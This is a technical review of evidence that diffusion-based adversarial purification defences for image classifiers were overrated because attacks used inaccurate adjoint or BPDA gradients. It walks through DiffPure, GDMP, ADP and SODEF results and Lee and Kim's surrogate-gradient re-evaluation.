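# Was the robustness of diffusion purification overestimated because of weak gradients?

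## Diffusion purification and how attacks on it are measured

Diffusion purification defends an image classifier against images altered to fool it. Before an image reaches the classifier, the defence adds random Gaussian noise and then removes it step by step with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. This is meant to remove the alteration along with the noise. The approach became prominent with DiffPure, which *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reported to withstand attacks better than the best classifiers trained specifically to resist them.

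Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, the derivative of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each one. Calculating this gradient through a long chain of random denoising steps takes a lot of computation, so early tests used approximations. A high robustness score could therefore mean either that the purifier had removed the attack or that a poor gradient had sent the attack in the wrong direction. Lee and Kim (2023) raised this doubt in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, a year after DiffPure. In May 2026, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) were still warning, in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, that approximate gradients risk overestimating robustness.

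### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an image that is very close to an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. Most work in this dispute measures closeness by the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, meaning the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the usual limit is 4/255. People rarely notice changes of this size.

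The tests assume a white-box attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain that a white-box attacker facing a randomised defence knows the architecture, the weights, the whole defence and the distribution of the random numbers, but not the values the defence will draw when it processes the image.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly after an attack within the limit. Nie and colleagues estimated it on 512 randomly chosen test images, because attacking the full test set would have taken too much computation. With so few images, sampling alone leaves a standard error of about two percentage points, so a three-point difference between two published figures could be due to sampling. The larger problem is that the result depends on the attack. A better attack may succeed on images where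 a given one fails, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can work.

The basic tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. Write $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. PGD repeats the update

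$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\left(x^{i} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{i}), y)\right)$$

At each round the attacker computes the gradient, keeps only its sign, and moves every colour value by a small fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value outside the limit back within it. Lee and Kim used 200 rounds with $\eta$ = 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five moves in one direction are enough to reach the 8/255 limit, so most of the rounds search the permitted region.

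PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves the pixels just as far with a bad gradient as with a good one. With a bad gradient, however, the changes are effectively random, and random changes of this size seldom fool a classifier. An attack that fails for this reason cannot be distinguished from a strong defence by the final score alone.

Researchers had good reason to trust PGD on ordinary classifiers. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But the conjecture depends on correct gradients, which are hard to obtain through a purifier.

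### Adding noise and taking it away

Let $x_a$ be the image as the attacker left it. The purifier first chooses a noise level $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise) and jumps there in a single calculation:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every colour value, and $\bar\alpha$ is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. DiffPure uses $t^*$ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, which makes $\bar\alpha$ about 0.90 with the usual noise schedule. The image keeps about 95% of its contrast and receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where colour values run from −1 to 1. The attacker can change each colour value by at most 8/255, which is 0.063 on that scale, or about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The intuition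 behind the defence is that the much larger random noise drowns out the attacker's small, carefully arranged pattern.

The way back takes many small steps. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, trained beforehand on clean images, looks at the noisy picture and estimates the noise in it. Each step subtracts a little of that estimate and then adds a little new noise. In the discrete version that Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, set out, the step from noise level $t$ to $t-1$ is

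$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - \kappa_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad \kappa_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

In this formula $t$ counts steps, usually out of a thousand, and $\kappa_t$ sets how much of the estimated noise the step subtracts. The factor $\alpha_t$ belongs to one step, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to step $t$, $z$ is another draw of Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. DiffPure treats the same process as continuous in time and solves a stochastic differential equation (an equation of motion with a random term) running backwards from $t^*$ to 0:

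$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left(x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\right)dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\;d\bar w$$

Here the network is $s_\theta$, the score, which points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and $d\bar w$ is the random term. A computer also has to solve this equation in small steps. DiffPure uses steps of 0.001, so going from $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0$ takes about 100 steps, each requiring a run of the network. The classifier receives the image only after the last step.

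The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise between removing the attack and preserving the image. Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of attacked and clean images can only decrease as noise accumulates, so more noise should leave less of the attack. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean original, and two of the three terms in that bound grow with $t^*$. Too much noise destroys the object along with the perturbation, and the diffusion model may then replace it with a plausible object from another class. Neither result shows how much of an attack survives at $t^*$ = 0.1, so this had to be measured experimentally by attacking the defense.

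Lee and Kim's experiments on CIFAR-10 confirm this trade-off. As they increased the noise from 30 to 300 diffusion steps, accuracy on clean images kept falling, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

### Why the gradient is hard to get

To attack the whole system, PGD needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the original pixels, and the path from those pixels to the loss runs through every denoising step. In principle this is only the chain rule. The attacker runs the purifier forwards, computes the loss, and then works backwards, multiplying in the derivative of one step after another:

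$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

Differentiating through the whole chain of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. The derivative of each step depends on the network's internal values during that step, and the backward pass cannot start until the last step has finished. Standard software therefore stores the internal values of every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the length of the chain. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim filled 40 GB with 20 denoising steps. Kang and colleagues found that plain backpropagation could not reach 30 steps on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, with 16 images at a time. DiffPure has about 100 steps. *ADBM* (2024) lists several workarounds researchers have tried: estimating the gradient by solving a second differential equation, differentiating a shorter chain instead of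 the full one, and recomputing each step during the backward pass instead of storing its internal values.

Depth may also make the derivative of little use to an attacker, even when it is computed exactly. Kang and colleagues count thousands of network layers in such a chain, and the derivative of a computation that deep can shrink to almost nothing or blow up.

Randomness separately complicates both attacking the purifier and scoring the attack. The purifier draws noise at the start and again at every step, so the same picture comes out different each time. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows three visibly different outputs for one input, and an attacker needs one perturbation that works on all of them. A gradient from a single run is specific to that run's random numbers, which will not come up again. As Du and colleagues put it, a random defence produces a distribution of predictions for an image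 rather than a single one, and the reported accuracy can depend on how many times the tester purifies each final image and what counts as a failure.

### Averaging over the noise, and standing in for the gradient

The general answer to randomness is expectation over transformation, or EOT. It comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), where the random element was the physical world: changes of angle and viewpoint undid adversarial examples that had worked on the original image file. The remedy was to optimise the average result over many random transformations. Applied to a purifier $P$, the attacker runs it $k$ times on the same image, with new noise each time, and averages the gradients:

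$$g_{\mathrm{EOT}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{h=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(P_h(x)), y)$$

Averaging the gradient over several runs reduces its random error, but halving that error takes four times as many runs. Nie and colleagues settled on 20 runs after finding that more did not lower DiffPure's robust accuracy further, though they tested this with their own approximate gradient. The same number appears in later work. *AMRM-Pure* (July 2026) tests its purifier against PGD with 200 rounds and 20 runs per round.

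Together those settings take so much computation that shortcuts were tempting even for researchers with no wish to make the defence look stronger. Two hundred rounds of 20 runs make 4,000 purifications for one image. At 100 denoising steps each, that is 400,000 runs of the diffusion network, or about 200 million for a test set of 512 images, before counting the backward passes. Lee and Kim say that a single experiment with a chain of only 30 network calls takes almost ten days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

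The boldest shortcut is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues devised for defences that have no usable derivative at all. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but on the way back differentiates something simpler in its place. Many defences return a picture that looks much like the one they received, so the simplest stand-in is the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged:

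$$\nabla_x f(P(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\ \text{ at } u = P(x)$$

The attacker purifies the image, computes which direction to change the purified image in to make the classifier misclassify it, and applies that change to the original. The backward pass skips the purifier, which avoids the memory problem. The gradient is slightly wrong in each round, but the errors can average out over many rounds.

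BPDA works when the defence behaves roughly like the identity, as JPEG compression and simple blurring filters do. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how different purifiers respond to clean images and finds that diffusion models do not behave this way, because they make strong, structured changes even when there is nothing to remove. Two functions can also give similar outputs but have very different slopes. If a purifier erased some pattern completely, its true derivative in that direction would be zero, while the identity's is one, and an attacker using BPDA would keep changing the image in a direction that has no effect on the purifier's output. So if a diffusion purifier withstands BPDA, that is weak evidence that it is robust.

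### The precedent of 2018

Researchers had seen this kind of failure before. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attack, but without a mathematical proof. Seven appeared robust because of obfuscated gradients, the team's term for gradients that a defence has made useless to an attacker without making the classifier any harder to fool. The team's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

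They found three ways this happens. A gradient may be missing or incorrect, for instance because the defence rounds its values. It may be random, so that a single sample is misleading. Or it may vanish or explode in a very deep computation, typically where a defence runs a neural network repeatedly on its own output. A diffusion purifier is random and very deep by design, and differentiating it approximately can also give an incorrect gradient.

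One of the broken defences, PixelDefend, was a direct predecessor of DiffPure. It used an older type of generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby, and its inventors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to about 8/255. They had dismissed an attack through the whole system as impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%. PixelDefend kept its output within a small fixed distance of its input, so the identity function was a fair substitute for the purifier when computing gradients. DiffPure has no such constraint, so evaluators could not rely on the same attack to reveal its weaknesses.

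Another of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its inventors had said that attacking over a larger range of random choices was computationally impossible, but EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Athalye and colleagues concluded from such cases that making a defence take ten times as long to attack does not make it more robust. On that view, a diffusion chain too long to fit in a graphics card's memory makes robustness harder to measure but does not increase it.

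Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, including attacks without gradient access doing better than attacks with it, and unlimited perturbations failing to reach 100% success. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but later researchers took the absence of these signs as evidence that their defences did not obfuscate gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which appeared within weeks of DiffPure, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued that the list could not serve as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that inject noise.

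## The 2022 claim: DiffPure and the adjoint gradient

The case for DiffPure rested on a theorem about noise and on attacks that took the purifier into account. The theorem, that added noise brings attacked and clean images closer together as populations, comes with a formula for the rate. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images at noise level $t$, and $q_t$ that of attacked images. Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them changes at the rate

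$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta(t)\,D_F(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

$D_F$ is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions coincide, so the KL divergence can only fall.

The theorem holds for every attacked distribution, including one that an attacker has tuned to survive purification, so it cannot separate weak attacks from strong ones. The team's bound on the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean original $x$ can be put into numbers:

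$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\,C_s$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's perturbation, $\gamma$ is half the total of $\beta$ up to $t^*$, $C_\delta$ grows with the number of colour values, and $C_s$ reflects the largest score. With DiffPure's CIFAR-10 settings, the middle term is at least about 27, while a perturbation within the 8/255 limit has a length of at most about 3.5. The bound is therefore too loose to determine how the purified image will be classified.

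### The results against AutoAttack

The main alternative to DiffPure was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier itself on attacked images. To compare the two, Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, the package of attacks behind RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Its standard version combines four attacks. Three use gradients, and two of those are forms of APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. A second version, meant for randomised defences, runs two APGD attacks with EOT. Nie and colleagues ran both versions and reported the lower accuracy.

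On CIFAR-10, DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design reached 65.24% without extra training images. On ImageNet, at a limit of 4/255, DiffPure scored 40.93% with a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training. With the larger WideResNet-50-2, it scored 44.39%, compared with 39.25% for adversarial training.

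All of these figures come from samples of 512 images. Purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image took about ten and a half seconds on a V100 graphics processor, 190 times as long as classifying it alone, and an attack repeats this thousands of times. To check the sample, Nie and colleagues ran the adversarially trained classifiers on the same images. Ten of the eleven CIFAR-10 classifiers in the ℓ∞ comparison scored higher on the sample than on the full test set, by up to three points. The sample was therefore slightly easier than the full set, but for both sides of the comparison. The three-point lead with ResNet-50 is the least secure, because they report an uncertainty of nearly two points for that result.

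DiffPure was also attractive because it did not depend on knowing the attack in advance. In a comparison using ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under such attacks, while DiffPure kept 70.0%. When the limit applied to the overall (ℓ2) length of the perturbation instead, the classifier kept 19.2% and DiffPure 70.9%. When the attacker slightly warped the image, they kept 4.8% and 55.0%. But DiffPure had almost no lead over classifiers trained for the ℓ2 attack used in the test, with 78.58% accuracy to their 78.32%.

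### How earlier purifiers were tested

DiffPure also faced a harder test than earlier purifiers, which were usually attacked with BPDA combined with EOT. In *Stochastic Security* (2020), Hill, Mitchell and Zhu used this attack, replacing the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients, and called it the strongest known attack on defences that preprocess the image. Their own purifier kept 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack.

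In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) raised that to about 70% with ADP, a method closely related to DiffPure. ADP adds Gaussian noise once, moves the image along the score in deterministic steps, and averages the classifier's output over ten purifications. Yoon and colleagues listed an attack using the purifier's full gradient as one they considered, but their main results don't include a figure for it.

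In February 2022, shortly before DiffPure appeared, Croce, Gowal and colleagues published *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, which re-tested nine defences that do extra computation on each image at test time. All nine were less robust than originally reported. ADP's robust accuracy fell from 69.71% to 33.7% when the team attacked it using APGD and EOT, without the BPDA stand-in. They warned that BPDA with the identity can weaken when a defence runs for many iterations, and noted that AutoAttack was not designed for test-time defences.

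GDMP, a second diffusion purifier from 2022, shows how much the choice of attack mattered. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, wanted to use more noise without losing the picture. They therefore pulled each denoising step back towards the image that had arrived, by shifting the mean of the step by

$$-\,s_t\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} D(x_t,\,x_{a,t})$$

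$D$ measures the difference between the image being denoised and an equally noisy copy of the input, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step, and $s_t$ sets the strength of the pull toward the input. Too strong a pull would restore the adversarial perturbation along with the image, so Wang and colleagues made it strongest while the noise was still much larger than the perturbation and weakened it as the noise fell.

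GDMP's headline result on CIFAR-10 was 90.1% robust accuracy under PGD, but that attack used only the classifier's gradient, not the purifier's. Under BPDA with EOT, accuracy was 79.57%, and Lee and Kim obtained about 76% when they repeated the BPDA attack a year later. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues ran BPDA with a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times the usual one, and accuracy fell only from 73.71% to 68.8%. Such a small drop at such a large limit suggests that the attack's gradients were inaccurate.

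The table gives figures for the three purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each team reported the figures for its own defence, except for the last ADP figure, which comes from Croce and colleagues. Because the samples and attack settings differ, the figures are better compared within a column than across columns.

| Attack | ADP | GDMP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.14% | 93.50% | 89.02% |
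| Gradient of the classifier alone | 80.24% | 90.10% | 89.58% |
| Queries only, no gradient | 80.80% | 87.44% | 85.42% |
| BPDA with EOT | 69.71% | 79.57% | 81.40% |
| Gradient through the purifier | 33.7% | not reported | 70.64% |

By the standard of DiffPure's predecessors, Nie and colleagues could have reported 81.40%. They chose a test that lowered the figure by almost eleven points and was the first in this line of work to compare a diffusion purifier with adversarial training on the latter's own benchmark.

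They also offered the Square Attack result as direct evidence that their defence did not hide its gradients, because an attack without gradients had done worse than attacks with them. Test results for ADP weaken that inference. Yoon and colleagues attacked ADP with SPSA, a query attack that estimates the slope from the outputs for many slightly altered images. With ADP's noise switched off, SPSA cut accuracy to 47.6%, while BPDA left it at 76.87%. A query attack doing better than a gradient attack is one of the 2018 warning signs. With the noise switched on, SPSA left accuracy at 80.80% and the warning sign disappeared, yet Croce and colleagues cut ADP's accuracy to 33.7%. The noise had made the query attack's comparisons unreliable without making the system anything like 80% robust, and the same could have happened with Square Attack and DiffPure.

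### Deriving the adjoint method

The last row of the table depends on a gradient through about 100 denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation through that many steps would not fit in memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats the gradient as changing continuously along the chain and computes it by solving a separate differential equation.

Write the deterministic part of DiffPure's reverse equation as $v(x,t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)(x + 2s_\theta(x,t))$. Purification runs from $t^*$ down to 0, and a small step of length $h$ takes the image from $x_t$ to

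$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v(x_t,t) + \text{noise}$$

Let $a_t = \partial L/\partial x_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at level $t$. The size of the noise depends on $t$ but not on the image, so it drops out when the step is differentiated, and the chain rule gives

$$a_t = a_{t-h} - h\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a_{t-h}$$

Moving $a_{t-h}$ to the left, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero turns this into a differential equation:

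$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a$$

The starting value $a_0$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image, computed with one backward pass through the classifier. The attacker then solves the equation from 0 up to $t^*$, the opposite direction to purification. Multiplying the result by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$, about 0.95, accounts for the initial noising step and gives the gradient with respect to the original pixels.

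The difficulty is that $\partial v/\partial x$ depends on the image at each level, and the purifier has moved on from those images. The adjoint method recovers them by solving the image's own equation backwards at the same time, starting from the purified result. This gives the augmented stochastic differential equation, so called because it joins the gradient to the image:

$$d\begin{pmatrix}x\\ a\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}v(x,t)\\ -\left(\partial v/\partial x\right)^{\top}a\end{pmatrix}dt + \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{\beta(t)}\\ 0\end{pmatrix}d\bar w, \qquad t: 0 \to t^*$$

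The upper row retraces the path of the image, and the lower row computes the gradient along it. At any moment the computer holds only one image, one gradient and the internal values of a single run of the network, so it uses the same amount of memory for ten steps as for a thousand. It never has to compute the full matrix $\partial v/\partial x$, which would have more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, because one backward pass through the network gives the product of this matrix with $a$ directly.

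Retracing a random path also requires the random numbers that produced it. *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2020), the source of Nie and colleagues' method, showed how to regenerate those numbers from a single stored seed. The procedure repeatedly halves the time interval until it reaches the required time, drawing the same value at each midpoint as before. For a chain of $L$ steps, ordinary backpropagation needs memory and time proportional to $L$, while this method needs constant memory but time proportional to $L\log L$.

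Li and colleagues also proved that if both equations are solved perfectly in continuous time, the result equals the true gradient for the noise actually drawn, with probability one. The guarantee is weaker for a computer, which advances in finite steps. Under suitable conditions, the computed gradient converges to the true one as the step size goes to zero. They left open how quickly it converges for solvers in general.

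### What finite steps do to the gradient

DiffPure takes about a hundred steps using the Euler–Maruyama method, the simplest solver for equations with noise. The classifier receives the output of those steps, so an attacker wants their exact derivative. The adjoint method instead approximates the derivative of the underlying continuous equation. For this reason, Du and colleagues classify DiffPure's gradients as approximate, although Nie and colleagues wrote of computing "full gradients".

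Most of the error comes from reconstructing the intermediate images. *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (Zhuang, Dvornek et al., 2020) studied this error for equations without noise. The solver treats going forward and backward in time as two separate problems, and its small errors in one direction do not cancel those in the other. For $dz/dt = kz$, one of the paper's test equations, an Euler step of length $h$ multiplies $z$ by $1 + hk$ going forward and by $1 - hk$ going backward, so each pair of steps multiplies $z$ by $1 - h^2k^2$. If $hk$ is 0.1, only 37% of the starting value remains after 100 steps forward and 100 back. Steps ten times smaller raise that to 90% but require ten times the computation.

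For a solver of order $p$ (Euler's method has order 1), Zhuang and colleagues found that each step $k$ contributes to the reconstruction error in proportion to

$$e_k = D_k + (-1)^{p+1} D_k^{-1}$$

where $D_k$ is the derivative of the final state with respect to the state at step $k$. When $p$ is odd the two terms have the same sign and cannot cancel. When $p$ is even they cancel only if $D_k$ is the identity, which means a process that changes nothing. In *MALI* (2021), too, the mismatch between the two paths is an unavoidable consequence of numerical solvers.

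The inverse in that formula looks unfavourable for purification. A purifier is supposed to draw many noisy versions of a picture towards the same clean one, which makes $D_k$ small in many directions and its inverse large. Running the process backwards therefore spreads nearby images apart and magnifies any error. Zhuang and colleagues did not study purifiers or random equations, so their analysis gives a reason to suspect DiffPure's gradients but does not estimate how wrong they were. Their experiments do show that the problem can matter in practice. When they trained image classifiers built from deterministic equations, saving the forward path halved the error rate compared with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the path.

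Nie and colleagues knew that their gradient depended on the step size and made two checks. In the first, they replaced the images with a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution, for which a formula gives the true gradient, and found that the adjoint error shrank steadily as they reduced the step size. The score of a Gaussian is linear, which makes this case much easier than a neural network acting on the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. The check confirmed that the method worked as designed, but it did not show how accurate the gradient was for images.

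In the second check, which used the real system, reducing the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 hardly changed DiffPure's robust accuracy. This is better evidence against the idea that coarse steps alone had weakened the attack. But the check would not have exposed a fault common to both step sizes, such as a coding error or a gradient too erratic to follow.

An attack can still work with an imprecise gradient. PGD and its variants for the ℓ∞ limit use only the sign of the gradient for each colour value, so errors in the gradient's size don't matter unless they also flip many of the signs. The only way to find out whether that had happened to DiffPure was to attack it with a different gradient. Lee and Kim did so in 2023 and measured a robust accuracy of 46.84%.

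### Random and deterministic denoising

Nie and colleagues had another explanation for DiffPure's strength, which was its randomness. A diffusion model can also denoise without drawing new noise at each step, by following an ordinary differential equation (ODE) that produces the same distribution of images at every noise level:

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left(x + s_\theta(x,t)\right)dt$$

Nie and colleagues replaced the random equation with this one, kept $t^*$ at 0.1 and ran AutoAttack again. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. The only remaining randomness was the noise added at the start. They suggested that the deterministic path made the defence easier for an adaptive attacker to break.

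Adding more randomness did not keep improving robustness. When they also drew $t^*$ at random for each purification, average robust accuracy was 72.14% with $t^*$ within 0.015 of its usual value and 69.21% with $t^*$ within 0.025. Both results varied enough between runs to be consistent with no effect.

The 31-point gap between random and deterministic denoising has two possible explanations. Fresh noise at every step may leave the attacker with no single perturbation that works against most of the possible denoising paths. Or the noise may have degraded the gradient, so that AutoAttack searched effectively only against the deterministic version. AutoAttack relied on the adjoint method against both versions, so the experiment could not show whether the random version was more robust or the attack on it was weaker.

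## The 2023 re-test with a shortened purification chain

If AutoAttack did poorly against DiffPure because of bad gradients, a better gradient should lower DiffPure's accuracy. Lee and Kim (International Conference on Computer Vision, 2023) did not have enough memory to compute DiffPure's exact gradient either. Instead, they computed the exact gradient of a shorter chain, used it to build the attack images, and tested those images on the full defence.

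### How the surrogate process works

The surrogate process starts from the same noise level as DiffPure and uses the same network, but its steps are five times as long (0.005 instead of 0.001), so it removes the same total noise in 20 steps. Ordinary backpropagation can differentiate a chain of that length directly, without solving a second equation or reconstructing images.

Other purifiers work through numbered noise levels, and for these the attacker needs a step that can jump over several levels at once. At level $\tau_i$ the network first estimates the clean image,

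$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_{\tau_i} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{\tau_i}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_{\tau_i})}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{\tau_i}}}$$

and the step then adds back as much noise as belongs at the next level on the list:

$$x_{\tau_{i-1}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{\tau_{i-1}}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{\tau_{i-1}}-\sigma^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_{\tau_i}) + \sigma z$$

Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ controls how much of the added noise is new. Because the formula works for any pair of levels, the attacker can space them as widely as needed to fit the computation in memory. GDMP, for example, purifies each image in four successive rounds, each time adding 36 levels of noise and removing them in 36 steps. Lee and Kim's surrogate kept the four rounds and the 36 levels but used six denoising steps per round, for a total of 24 instead of 144.

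The attack uses PGD with EOT and runs the surrogate 20 times in each round. After 200 rounds, the finished image goes through the real defence with all its steps, and only that result counts. A poor surrogate can therefore weaken the attack but cannot exaggerate its success.

The surrogate also approximates the full purification process much more closely than BPDA's identity function does, because it contains the same network and denoises toward the same clean images. *LoRID* (2024), a later paper on purification, describes the method as computing the gradient "in a skipping manner" and calls the resulting attacks significantly stronger than adjoint ones, but only as a rule of thumb.

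### Changing only the gradient

Lee and Kim used a fixed set of 512 CIFAR-10 images and a limit of 8/255, and repeated each experiment five times. Reusing the same images makes comparisons between attacks more reliable than you would expect from a sample this size, since an unusually easy sample would raise all the figures together. The table gives their results under PGD with EOT for DiffPure and for a deterministic version that follows the ODE and takes only ten steps.

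| Defence | Gradient used by the attack | Steps differentiated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.38 ± 1.03% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 20 | 46.84 ± 1.44% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 10 | 50.12 ± 1.18% |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Surrogate | 4 | 62.93 ± 1.02% |
| Deterministic, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.47 ± 0.99% |
| Deterministic, 10 steps | Exact | 10 | 35.96 ± 0.89% |
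| Deterministic, 10 steps | Surrogate | 4 | 36.41 ± 1.30% |

Replacing the adjoint gradient with the 20-step surrogate lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 27.5 points. Even a four-step surrogate for the hundred-step chain lowered accuracy by more than 11 points compared with the adjoint method. Accuracy kept falling as the surrogate became longer, but only by about three points between ten steps and 20. This suggests the exact gradient would not have lowered it much further. *ADBM* later measured an accuracy of 45.83% with an exact gradient and the same number of rounds and runs.

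The deterministic version allows a more direct comparison because its ten steps fit in memory. The exact gradient beat the adjoint by 34.5 points on this defence, and the four-step surrogate came within half a point of the exact gradient.

One earlier result doesn't fit neatly with this. Nie and colleagues brought their own deterministic version of DiffPure down to 39.86% using adjoint gradients and AutoAttack, whereas Lee and Kim's adjoint attack left theirs at 70.47%. So the adjoint method cannot be that weak against every deterministic purifier. Some of the difference may come from Lee and Kim's steps of 0.01, which were ten times as coarse as those in standard DiffPure, because the adjoint method does worst with coarse steps. Lee and Kim's 34.5-point gap is good evidence that adjoint gradients can fail badly, but it probably overstates how badly they failed in Nie and colleagues' experiment.

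GDMP's accuracy fell further than DiffPure's, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with surrogate gradients. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because PGD ran for 200 rounds and BPDA for 100, but it is hard to believe that another 100 rounds of BPDA with the identity function would have lowered accuracy by 51 points.

Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defence that contains no diffusion model. It passes the features a classifier extracts from an image through an ODE designed to bring nearby starting points to the same place. Its inventors had computed the attack's gradients with the adjoint method and reported 57.76% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.69% for the adversarially trained classifier it was built on. With ordinary backpropagation through the ODE, AutoAttack reduced SODEF's robust accuracy to 49.28%, so adding the defence had made the classifier easier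 to fool.

SODEF is useful evidence because it is deterministic. Randomness could not have interfered with the attack, and the standard version of AutoAttack is suitable. In 2022, Croce and colleagues independently tested SODEF on images made by attacking only its underlying classifier, which required no gradient through the ODE. Robust accuracy was 52.2% with SODEF and 53.9% for the classifier alone. Both studies, using different attacks, found SODEF no more robust than its underlying classifier.

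### A worked example with one number

A purifier that acts on a single number shows how an adjoint gradient can go wrong. Let each step, of length $h$, move $x$ to

$$x + h\left(\tanh(4x) - x\right)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, so repeated steps pull positive numbers towards 1 and negative numbers towards −1. The values 1 and −1 stand for two clean images, and 0 is the boundary between them. From $x$ = 0.1, which is close to the boundary, a first step with $h$ = 0.5 leads to 0.240 and a second leads to 0.492.

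The derivative of one step is

$$1 + h\left(4\left(1-\tanh^2(4x)\right) - 1\right)$$

This equals 2.21 at 0.1 and 1.39 at 0.240. By the chain rule, the exact derivative of the two steps together is 2.21 × 1.39, or about 3.08, so a small change to the input changes the output by about three times as much.

The adjoint method keeps only the final value, 0.492, and works backwards. With Euler steps, it first gets a factor of 0.65 from the derivative at 0.492. It then steps back to 0.257, slightly above the true intermediate value of 0.240, and gets a factor of 1.30. The product is about 0.85, little more than a quarter of the exact derivative. A second backward step would end at about −0.001 instead of the original starting value of 0.1.

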